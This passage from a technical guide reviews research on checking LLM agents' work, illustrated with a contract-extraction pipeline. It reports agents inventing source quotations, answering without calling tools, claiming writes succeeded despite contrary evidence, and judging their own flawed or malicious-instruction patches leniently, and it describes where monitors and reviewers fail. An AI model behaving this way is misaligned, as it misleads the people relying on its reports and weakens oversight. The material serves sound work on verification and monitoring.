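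The same researchers then added a sentence to the prompt requiring the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87% overall. This worked where Kraishan's instruction had not, plausibly because the value was visibly unusable and the model needed only an accepted way to report it. A number that is off by 20% isn't visibly wrong, so the status line, though easy to add, doesn't replace a program that checks the number against what is expected.

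Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, built such a program, which derives its rules from records of fault-free runs instead of using handwritten ones. It looks for regularities, such as a field that is always positive, an identifier that always matches the one requested, or two fields that always have the same linear relation, and keeps a rule only if every example obeys it. When a later result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result in place and appends a warning.

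To test the detector on faults it wasn't designed for, the researchers had someone who hadn't seen its rule types write faults based on a published list of production incidents. The detector caught about 46% of them. It caught 25 of 30 violations in structured values but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text. The contract run's tools return pages of prose, where the detector is weak. Rules of this kind could check `terms_b.csv`, but not whether a scanned clause has lost a sentence.

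The warnings didn't raise task completion on these faults, because agents already completed about two thirds of the tasks despite the faults. Completion is a crude measure here, though, because about two thirds of the runs in which corrupted values spread still counted as completed. Corrupted values spread in roughly one in five of the runs where the researchers could track them. The tasks came from a benchmark called ToolMaze, whose own faults usually blocked completion. When the researchers ran the same tasks with those faults, the warnings raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

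In an audit on ToolMaze, the detector flagged only 1.39% of fault-free tool results. At that rate, reading 240 contracts would produce about three false alarms.

### Answers that no tool produced

Form and value checks need a tool result to examine, but agents sometimes report a result without having executed any tool call. Gurram also counted how often this happened, and the rate ranged from 0% to 42.5% depending on the model. The true rates are probably higher, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge identified.

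The harness caused much of the problem. Among the commercial models, 469 runs contained no executed tool call. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% through a native function-calling interface. A builder can remove most of this problem by stopping the model's output after each tool call, or by rejecting a final answer that follows an unexecuted call.

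An agent can give a correct answer without using its tools, and comparing the answer with the source document won't reveal this. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a case at the chipmaker Infineon, where agents extract technical values from component datasheets. One model passed the accuracy check on every claim without opening a datasheet. The harness required the answer to fit a fixed schema, and on this model's server that setting blocked the token that begins a tool call. The model filled in the schema with the right values and invented quotations from the source. The developers fixed the problem by having the model submit its answer through a tool call.

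Builders may not expect this risk from form checks, but here enforcing the form stopped the agent from doing the work. A person found the fault by reading a trace. Ye and Lin then wrote two rules that check only which tools the agent called. One flags an answer if the agent never navigated the document. The other flags it if the agent navigated but never used the text search or table extraction, which could have served as a second check.

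The rules flagged none of 207 ordinary runs with correct values, although these runs covered only 25 different claims. They also caught all 50 planted faults, but the researchers had created those faults by removing exactly the tools the rules look for. This shows that the rules work as written, but it doesn't show that they catch most defective runs.

A further test showed what they miss. The researchers left the tools working but had them return either empty content or pages from the wrong datasheet. Eight of the 100 runs produced an answer. All eight answers were wrong, though six correctly reported what the wrong datasheet said. Searching the intended document for the agent's quotation is a useful additional check. It flagged all 11 of the wrong-datasheet runs that had stored a quotation.

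In the contract run, a rule of this kind would let the pipeline accept a file's row only if a recorded call had opened every page of that file. This would catch the subagent that opened only 50 of its 80 files and guessed the rest correctly, but not the one that read the amendment to contract 117 and still recorded 30.

### State after a write

A state check, also called a postcondition check, reads the file or database after a write instead of relying on the tool's success message. After the second subagent saves `terms_b.csv`, the harness opens the file and compares it with the rows the subagent sent. This catches a write that silently failed or stopped halfway, and a file that another subagent has since overwritten. It doesn't catch the wrong 30 in row 117, because the tool saved that value exactly as the subagent wrote it.

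Agents don't reliably reread a record on their own after trying to update it. In one *SSCBench* experiment (He, Dong et al., 2026), a simulated airline's booking tool reported success but left the reservation unchanged. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before relying on the update in all 29 runs. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 2 of 25, Claude Sonnet 5 in 1 of 27 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in none of 30.

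In 84 of 141 runs across five models, agents had not seen the true state in time, and in all 84 they treated the update as made. In the other 57 they had seen it, but in 17 of those they still treated the update as made. When the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs in which agents did so fell from 61 to 18 out of 115.

It is therefore safer for the harness to do the rereading. It should also hold back the next step if the state is wrong, because agents may ignore a contradiction in front of them, as they did in most of the failed runs in the previous section.

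In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) tested whether state checks make an agent's final claims more accurate. Some tools reported success when the requested change had not happened, and others reported failure when it had. Each model did the same tasks with and without access to a check of the actual state. Over 144 matched pairs, the check lowered the rate of wrong final claims by 28 percentage points. The drop was 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could use the check but already reported cautiously enough to avoid the wrong claims without it.

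This suggests that one benefit of state checks will shrink as models become more careful about what they claim, but it doesn't make the checks redundant. If an agent honestly reports "I could not confirm that the file was saved", the manager still doesn't know whether she has a file. Better reasoning can't always resolve the uncertainty. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, the agent sees the same timeout as it would if the payment had failed, so someone has to look at the account to find out which happened.

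The experiment deliberately triggered the faults that the check is meant to catch, so the 28-point improvement doesn't predict the gain in ordinary use. To estimate that gain, a builder would have to multiply the 28 points by how often tools misreport their results, and they may rarely do so.

### Handoffs

A handoff check tests whether the next agent has the original task and the evidence it needs. The first agent often has information that it fails to pass on. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examined 292 software builds in which a lead agent delegated work to subagents. In 29 of them (9.9%), the lead agent had the name of a required data field but never passed it on. Most of these cases were in compliance-review tasks, whose specification had no separate section on the interface. In those tasks, builds with this omission averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others.

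A program can catch many omissions by comparing the subagent's prompt with the acceptance criteria. In the contract run, it can require that all three prompts contain the words "the term now in force, after any amendments" and that the assigned files cover 001 to 240 without gaps or overlaps. One of the validators that Mulian and colleagues describe similarly uses text patterns and approximate matching to compare the output with the input and flag details that were shortened, changed or invented.

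Restrictions need particular care because a handoff can weaken them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests several ways this happens. A summary can turn an order to stop into a caveat. A plan or deadline placed before the restriction can make it look like a small change to work already under way. If an agent passes on an unresolved approval, a named person's duty can become an optional check. For example, if the manager wrote "do not enter a term for an unsigned contract", a summary such as "watch for missing signatures" would no longer forbid anything. The harness should copy restrictions word for word and keep them out of any text an agent may summarize.

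Unfinished work is harder to hand over because the first agent may not yet know what matters. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared agents that kept their memory with a relay of agents that each left a note for the next. The relay lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history. The loss was largest for problems at the edge of the model's ability, where a pattern becomes visible only after several attempts.

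Comparing the note with the task cannot reveal something the writer never understood, so the next agent needs access to the evidence as well as the note. If the second subagent stops after file 120 without having realized that amendments are on the last page, its successor needs the contracts that subagent processed as well as its 40 rows.

If each row of the returned results includes a page number and a short quotation, the lead agent's harness can search the contract for that quotation before merging the files. This catches invented sources. For contract 117, however, the quotation from page 2 is genuine, so the search succeeds even though the amendment has replaced the clause. A checker has to read the whole contract to catch that error.

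### After a failed check

Retrying after a failed check makes sense when the fault is likely to be temporary. In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, each retry had a 50% chance of clearing a timeout, network error or locked database, so three retries would clear about 88% of these faults. Retrying after a denied permission never worked, because those faults were permanent. A pipeline should therefore set a separate retry limit for each type of error.

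Repeating a write is riskier, because if the confirmation was lost, a retry can carry out the action twice. In Wang's experiment, tools that could recognize a repeated request lowered the rate of duplicate actions by 57 percentage points. For tools that can't, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends that the agent read the state before trying again. If the state is still unclear, the paper suggests that a future system could wait and check again, ask a person or stop safely. These steps depend on a reliable check of the state, because an agent that wrongly concludes a payment didn't go through will pay again.

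If a tool or source is permanently unavailable, the agent needs a new plan. In Kraishan's trials, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. When a tool disappeared, agents reached the fault-free end state in 39.9% of trials. No other fault clearly lowered the rate. An alert should therefore include alternatives. Panthi and Abdelfattah found that warnings without a list of other available tools did no better than no warning, while adding the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. If the scan of contract 117 were unreadable, for example, a useful alert would report the error and point to the text version in the archive.

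A new plan doesn't help if it's based on the old mistake, so the pipeline also has to discard the false belief. Agents can't always do this themselves. In the airline experiment, 14 of the 17 agents that relied on the false success message despite having seen the true state still endorsed the message at the end. If a check rejects row 117, the harness should remove the row from `terms_b.csv`, rebuild the merged table and the counts, and have the subagent reread the contract without seeing its earlier answer.

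He and colleagues distinguish correcting a belief from repairing its effects. Of the 27 agents that relied on the false message and saw the true state only afterward, 26 stopped endorsing the message. But a corrected statement doesn't reverse a payment or recall an email, and those repairs need separate state checks.

Before stopping as a last resort, a pipeline can give the agent a chance to correct its answer. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor whose code checks whether the values in the final answer appear in the tool results, and recalculates totals from the retrieved rows. If something doesn't match, the monitor sends the agent a correction and lets it resubmit once. A stronger model also steps in during the run after errors appear. Together, these measures raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered the share of wrong answers stated as fact from 17.3% to 10.8%.

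An early version of the monitor asked a model whether the answer was made up. It rejected 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones, so only slightly more than half of its rejections were right. The code checks are more precise, but they would pass the $32,000 answer, because a total correctly calculated from half the rows still matches the retrieved data.

Any rule that stops an agent early lowers the number of wrong answers, because the agent gives fewer answers. So Gurram compared a simple stopping rule with stopping at random. The rule stopped the agent after repeated tool errors or when an answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o mini, the rule stopped 186 tasks, 100 of which the same model had answered wrongly in a run without the rule. Stopping 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Part of the difference may be chance variation between runs,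 but a builder should make the same comparison before trusting a stopping rule.

If the acceptance criteria allow it, the pipeline in the contract run can still deliver its output when it has to stop on file 117. It can record that file as "unresolved", give the reason, and leave that one contract to a person.

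## Choosing who checks, and measuring what they catch

A program can confirm that row 117 holds a whole number and that the quoted sentence is on page 2, but finding the amendment on the last page takes a checker that reads the whole contract. That checker could be the subagent that wrote the row, the same model in a new session, a different model or a person. These options differ in what they can see and in how many of the subagent's mistakes they share.

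### Kinds of checker

| Checker | What it sees in the contract run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The subagent itself | The contract, the row and its own earlier reasoning | Tends to judge its own work leniently |
| The same model in a new session | Whatever the harness supplies, such as the contract and the row | May misread the same clause in the same way |
| A different model | The same material | Still shares many errors with the first model |
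| A program | The exact property that its rule covers | Passes any wrong value that fits the rule |
| A person | The contract, the row and the department's reason for wanting the table | Has time for only some of the 240 rows |

The harness determines whether a verdict has any effect. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) sets four conditions for a check to count as verification. The verdict must come from a component other than the one that did the work (*externality*). The harness must enforce the verdict instead of passing it to the agent as advice (*authority*). Each check must cover one level of the specification, such as the request, the plan or a single step, so that a rejection shows what to redo (*pairing*). Each level must allow only a limited number of rejections, after which the system declines to answer and names the level that failed (*bounded termination*).

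A subagent that rereads its own row in the same session fails the first condition. A second model whose comments go back to the subagent as suggestions meets the first condition but fails the second.

Afoud and Wu call a check in ordinary code a *gate* and a check by a model a *judge*. A *guard* controls the loop without assessing correctness, for instance by refusing to run the same action twice.

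Their pilot had 47 runs with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on five questions that each required four linked lookups. Each main configuration made ten attempts, two per question. The agents without checks answered none. They used up their steps or, when the researchers removed the step limit, repeated one tool call until the model provider cut them off. Agents with gates and guards answered eight correctly and declined the other two. The second attempt at each question exactly reproduced the first, so the result amounts to four correct answers on five questions.

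Adding a planner to the gated agents lowered the score to one in ten. In one planned run, the second lookup returned the wrong navigator, and the later steps relied on that answer. Each intermediate result was present, had the right type and appeared in a source, so it passed every gate, and no gate compared the steps with each other.

The pilot can't show that verification made the difference, because the gated agents also had guards. A guard against repeated actions could have stopped the endless tool calls on its own. Gates produced eight of the nine corrections without calling a model, and judges produced one. In that case, an agent had submitted placeholder text as its answer, and the researchers found that three lines of code could catch the same mistake. A builder can run a judge during development and write gates for the mistakes it catches repeatedly.

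### What the checker can see

An independent checker with a binding verdict can still lack the evidence it needs. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent make a series of changes whose success depended on simulated users it could not access directly. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes made no difference or made things worse.

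A separate judge then read the full artifact, each change and its own earlier verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the artifact showed whether it met the specification, the same judge accepted no false progress. This was a small pilot by two independent researchers, but it illustrates a general limit, which is that a judge can only use the evidence it is given. For example, if the department signed an amendment on paper and never scanned it, no model that reads the contract files can find it.

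A checker can find more errors by looking at the work in a different form. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, describes how the coding agent Cursor writes a web page, takes a screenshot and compares it with the request. The agent is still checking its own work, but a misplaced button is easier to see in a picture than in code. Meiklejohn presents this as a design principle and gives no measurements.

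### How well agents check their own work

Early research gave little reason to let a model check its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. Agents, however, can get outside feedback by running a program or querying a server and reading the result.

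Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how much this helps. They ran ten models three times each on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve by typing commands. In each run, they found the first moment when a complete solution existed. They rebuilt that state in a fresh environment by replaying the agent's commands, then graded it with the benchmark's official tests. They compared this grade with the outcome of the agent's first round of checks and the grade of the final result.

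In one run, the model GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. Its first full proof was wrong. The agent ran the proof software, got an error on line 13, changed one step and ran the software again without errors. This run counts as a wrong solution, a detected error and a successful repair.

| Measure | Meaning | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification trigger rate | Share of complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
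| Verification outcome rate | Share of those checks that gave a usable result | 99.4% | 98.8–100% |
| Detection rate | Share of wrong solutions that the checks flagged | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Error-signal precision | Share of flagged solutions that were wrong | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Correct pass rate | Share of correct solutions that passed | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Pass reliability | Share of passed solutions that were correct | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
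| Repair rate | Share of correctly flagged errors that the agent fixed | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

Agents almost always checked, and when they flagged a solution as wrong, they were usually right. But the checks missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions, and only about half of the solutions that passed were correct.

Stronger models didn't detect a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.6% of its wrong solutions, compared with 69.8% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. A plausible reason is that a weak model's errors often show up in the first test, while the errors a strong model still makes are subtler. But GPT-5.5 repaired 75.5% of the errors its checks exposed, while Qwen3.5-9B repaired 23.7% of its own.

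Across the ten models, repair rate and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98. This correlation overstates how much improving repair alone would raise accuracy, because successful repairs count toward final accuracy and strong models do better on both measures.

Average accuracy rose from 31.9% to 57.3% between the first complete solution and the end of the run. Judging from the figures for each model, roughly 18 of these 25 points came from repairing errors exposed in the first round. Agents apparently fixed other errors later, so the 61.4% detection rate understates what they found over the whole run.

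The labels are also imperfect. Three models marked where each solution was complete and what the checks showed. On 20 runs with human-reviewed labels, the models' accuracy ranged from 77% to 87%. They also counted an error as detected if a command's output revealed it, even when the agent overlooked it, so some errors counted as failed repairs may be ones the agent never noticed.

All ten models ran in the same harness, or scaffold, called Terminus-2. It gives the agent a single terminal and prompts it for an analysis, a plan and commands at each turn. Its standing instructions don't tell the agent to test a finished solution, which suggests that the models checked their work without being told to. A harness that requires tests, or one that limits the number of steps, could still change how often and how thoroughly agents check.

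Tool feedback is only as useful as the test the agent runs. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had four models write test suites from a specification alone. Only 30% to 56% of the suites, depending on the model, accepted a correct human-written program. An agent that trusts a faulty suite may change code that was already correct.

Luo and colleagues also tried to train a model to check solutions better. Usually, a student model imitates complete runs by a stronger teacher, so it learns how the teacher checks the teacher's solutions, which contain different mistakes from the student's. The researchers instead let the student write the first complete solution and had the teacher, GLM-5.2, take over to check and repair it. They kept the runs that ended correctly and trained the student only on the teacher's part.

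| Model | Accuracy before training | After imitating whole runs | After imitating checks of its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

The new method raised the accuracy of first solutions by 5.5 percentage points on average and increased the net gain from later corrections by 7.2 points. Imitating whole runs also lowered the smallest model's score on a separate coding benchmark from 62.0% to 36.1%, while the new method left it at 59.8%.

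### What a pass is worth

Pass reliability isn't a fixed property of a checker. It also depends on how many outputs were right before the check. Let *p* be that share, *c* the share of correct outputs that pass, and *d* the detection rate. Then:

pass reliability = *p* × *c* / (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*))

If 320 of 1,000 outputs are correct, which is close to the average in the study, a checker with the average rates passes 289 of the correct outputs and 262 of the 680 wrong ones. Of the 551 that pass, 52% are correct. If 900 of the 1,000 are correct, the same checker passes 812 of them and 39 of the 100 wrong ones, so 95% of the outputs it passes are correct.

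| Correct before the check | Correct among passed outputs | Wrong among flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 52% | 93% |
| 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 70% | 85% | 73% |
| 90% | 95% | 41% |

The last column matters for repairs. When 90% of outputs are correct, most flags are false alarms, so an agent that changes every flagged output will mostly change correct work. In such a pipeline, a flag should trigger a second check before any edit.

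The manager in the contract run therefore needs to know how often the agent's rows are correct before anyone checks them. She can estimate this by having someone compare a random sample of unchecked rows with the contracts. The detection rate may also fall as agents improve and their remaining errors become harder to find. In the 90% case this matters little, because even with a detection rate of 49%, a row that passed the check would still have a 94% chance of being correct.

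### Measuring a checker

One way to measure these rates is to plant errors. Suppose a person confirms that 100 rows of the contract table are correct, then alters 50 of them. The alterations should resemble the agent's real mistakes, such as ignoring an amendment or copying a delivery deadline. The checker gets all 100 rows with no indication of which were altered. If it flags 30 of the altered rows and 5 of the unaltered rows, its detection rate is 60% and it passes 90% of correct rows.

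If a checker catches 30 of 50 planted errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the margin shrinks to about 7 points either way.

Automated scoring can miscount what reviewers catch. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 Korean programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and used a program to match the reviewers' findings with the planted errors. The program could count a finding on the right line as a catch even if the finding described a different problem, and it counted real defects that nobody had planted as false alarms. Anyone who automates the matching should have a person read a sample of the matches.

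Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. Graded replays avoid this problem, because they use the mistakes the agent actually makes:

1. Save each output when it first becomes complete, before the check.
2. Record whether the checker passes or flags it.
3. Grade the saved copy with hidden tests or a careful human comparison, whatever the checker's verdict.
4. Let the agent respond to the flags, then grade the final version.

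Step 3 gives the detection rate and the pass reliability, and step 4 gives the repair rate. If people grade only the flagged outputs, they won't see the errors that the checker missed.

The test should also present work to the checker the way the real pipeline does, because a model that judges stored examples well may do worse on something it has just written.

### The same model in a new session

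Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared a model's ratings of its own work in the original conversation with its ratings of the same work in a new one. For code patches, they scored how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated the patch in a follow-up turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The model inflated its ratings mainly for incorrect patches.

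In another test, researchers hid malicious instructions in the code, and some patches followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch if it appeared as the model's own earlier output. Longer reasoning did not consistently prevent this. The bias was much weaker for work by other models or people, so a test on stored examples can make a self-check look better than it is.

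Song found a much smaller benefit from a new session. Reviewers in the original session scored 27.1% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are right. Reviewers in a new session scored 28.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is flawed because reviewers in the new session didn't see the original request, and Song couldn't check these records against the models' raw output. Still, starting a new session takes little effort, so Khullar and colleagues' results are reason enough to use one.

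Researchers disagree about whether knowing who wrote the work affects a reviewer's judgment. Khullar and colleagues found that explicitly telling a model it was the author had little effect by itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges scored work higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another author's. Hiding the author has no downside, so a pipeline may as well do it.

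Hiding the author doesn't entirely stop models from favoring their own work. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished code changes in new sessions without telling them who wrote the changes. The three GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong changes but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong changes. They also rejected fewer of their own correct changes than of other models' correct changes.

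### A different model as reviewer

Each reviewer in that experiment judged 1,090 pairs of code changes. Both changes in a pair came from the same model and answered the same request, but one failed hidden tests and the other passed. The reviewers could write and run their own tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% |
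| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

The ten models' verdicts were right 53% of the time overall. The lenient reviewers passed nearly everything. GPT-6 Astra was stricter, but it accepted wrong and correct changes at almost the same rate. Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, told the wrong change from the correct one in 19% of pairs.

These results look far worse than those Luo and colleagues measured for self-checks, probably in large part because the errors were different. Luo and colleagues graded solutions that the agent had not yet checked, while Cuadron and Gupta used changes that an agent had already submitted as finished. A second reviewer gets the errors that the first round missed, which are harder to find, so a detection rate measured on raw output doesn't apply to a checker later in the pipeline.

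Song's experiment gives more support for using a second model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the artifacts. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. Only 41% of the errors the mixed pair found were caught by both reviewers.

But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the artifacts where Song could compare them, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that may be due to chance. The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come more from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker outside reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

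The type of artifact may also matter. Claude in a new session scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%), while GPT-5.4 scored higher on the tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%). Song didn't test these differences for significance. A team with both models could use the planted-error test described above to find out which catches more errors in its own artifacts.

### Shared blind spots

Two checkers help most when they miss different errors. If each misses a share *m* of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

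*m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose two checkers each miss 39% of errors. If their misses are independent (ρ = 0), 15% of errors get past both. That rises to 39% if they always miss the same errors (ρ = 1), and the second checker then adds nothing.

Measured correlations lie between these extremes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for products in online shops, compared the errors of 21 judge configurations. The average correlation was 0.34 between models from different families and 0.53 between models from the same family. With these values, a second checker from another family would leave 23% of errors undetected, and one from the same family would leave 28%. The correlations cover every kind of judging mistake, including false alarms, so they're only a rough guide to shared misses.

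If the same correlation averages ρ across a panel of *n* judges, the panel provides about as much independent evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) independent judges. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, and the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on about 51 in 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one in 1,000. This is why a unanimous verdict can still be wrong, as in the model of majority votes discussed earlier.

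A judge from another company may still miss the same errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models give the same answers, including the same wrong answers, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. They adjusted for accuracy because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions.

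Nine judges in the study graded answers to difficult questions without seeing the solutions, and all gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B (51% against 41%). The preference for similar models remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

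Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They tested models from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. If the trend has continued, pairing two leading models gives less protection than it once did.

A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker passes 90.3% of correct outputs, their false alarms are independent, and the pipeline rejects anything either one flags, about 81% of correct outputs get through. Adding a second checker makes more sense if it has different evidence. In the contract run, a program that compares each row with the invoices the company has paid could expose an error that two models reading the same clause would both miss.

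### Separate evaluators and larger teams

A report by an engineer at Anthropic describes a design in which a planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator builds the software and a separate evaluator tests it. Before the generator writes code for a stage, it agrees with the evaluator on what counts as finished. One stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would, and if any score falls below a fixed threshold, the stage fails and the generator gets detailed feedback.

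In one comparison, a single agent and the full system each built a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full system's program produced playable games, but cost more than 20 times as much to build. The full system's planner had also written a much more ambitious specification, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed.

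At first, the evaluator found real problems but then dismissed them and approved the work. To correct this, the engineer repeatedly read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. He found it far easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

When a stronger model replaced the first one, the evaluator became unnecessary on tasks the generator could now do reliably, but it still helped on harder ones. A team that upgrades its model should therefore measure its checker again and may be able to drop some checks.

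Adding agents doesn't reliably make up for weak checks. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang et al., 2026) compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 throughout. The single agent answered 76.7% of questions correctly. Only one multi-agent design, EvoAgent, did better, reaching 79.7% with 1.27 times as many tokens. The other five scored between 67.9% and 74.9%.

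ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, used 4.3 times as many tokens as the single agent and scored 74.9%. It did much better than the single agent at following detailed instructions (85.3% against 63.1%) but much worse at competition math (4.4% against 48.9%). In a sample of 371 school math problems, the discussion turned 36 correct first answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6. These results come from GPT-4.1, which is an old model by now, but the risk remains for any design that lets a discussion overwrite an answer. A pipeline can reduce this risk by replacing the first answer only when a checker supplies specific evidence against it.

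### What a rejection achieves

Even when a verdict is correct, the agent still has to repair the work. Cuadron and Gupta studied this by giving agents chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code from the one before. When nobody told the agents whether their work had passed, their final code passed every hidden test in 51% of chains on average. When the researchers sent one message after each failed request, stating only that verification had failed, and allowed one attempt at repair, the average rose to 59%.

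Agents repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests by the next request without the message, depending on the model, and 28% to 60% with it. Starting again from the same code without the message didn't help. Four models also completed no more chains in three other harnesses than in the original one.

The repairs also made chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test 3 to 9 percentage points more common. The verdicts came from hidden tests, so they were more reliable than those of most real checkers. To test the effect of false alarms, the researchers rejected some correct work at random. About 98% of the needless repairs left the work correct. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half eliminated most of the gain.

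Detailed feedback helped more than repeated rejection. Two models received up to eight rejections without details, and the share of failures they repaired rose from 30% to between 54% and 59%, with little improvement after the fourth round. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rejections without details. So if a checker rejects row 117, the harness should tell the subagent that an amendment on the last page changes the term, and cite the page. The section on checking the final artifact covers checkers that return such evidence.

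## Checking the final artifact

A checker has to open the contract and the finished table to tell a subagent which page contradicts row 117. Many checkers read only the trace, even though a tool can report a change that never happened, as in the airline experiment described earlier. Much of the trace is also the agent's own prose, and a model may accept a claim like "all 240 rows verified" without checking it.

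LLM-as-a-Verifier, a system from 2026, reads and scores traces. Agent-as-a-Verifier, from the same year, runs checks on the delivered files and saves what it finds.

### Scoring a run

An agent often solves a task on one attempt and fails on another, so a pipeline can run the task several times and deliver the best result, if it has a way to identify it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a model the task and two traces and asks it to score each trace from 1 to 20.

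An ordinary model judge returns the single most likely score, which produces many ties. Suppose it gives one run a 60% chance of deserving 17 and a 40% chance of deserving 12, and another run 60% for 17 and 40% for 16. Both get 17. LLM-as-a-Verifier uses the probabilities to calculate the average, so the runs get 15.0 and 16.6. It then averages over several criteria and repetitions:

score = (1 / (*C* × *K*)) × Σ *p*(*v*) × *v*

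Here *C* is the number of criteria, *K* the number of repetitions and *p*(*v*) the probability of score *v*, and the sum runs over all criteria, repetitions and scores. For code, the three criteria cover the task's requirements, the format of the output and signs of errors in the logs. A small tournament then ranks the runs. Each run is first compared with two others, appearing once in each position in the prompt to cancel any position bias in the model. The remaining comparisons match every run against the early leaders.

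GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of the tasks in TerminalBench 2.0 in a single run. Using this method to score five runs per task and select one raised the rate to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

In one task, the agent had to rewrite a slow database query so that it ran faster and returned the same rows. In one run, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the other, it created a new database and never compared the outputs on the real one. Over 100 evaluations, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct run 12 times and declared a tie 88 times. LLM-as-a-Verifier preferred the correct run 77 times and the wrong one 23 times, but it was comparing how careful the two agents had been, whereas running both rewritten queries on the real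 database would have compared their answers.

### Collecting evidence about a result

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, found that scores can also be too close together to be useful. When they ran LLM-as-a-Verifier with GPT-5.6 Luna on 180 runs, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be partly because the model doesn't expose its probabilities, so the scores came from its written output.

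The paper's own system returns a certificate that lists the claims in a run, the conditions each claim must meet, the evidence and a verdict. Six model roles do the work in separate sessions. An ordinary program passes data between them and computes every verdict, so no model can award a pass.

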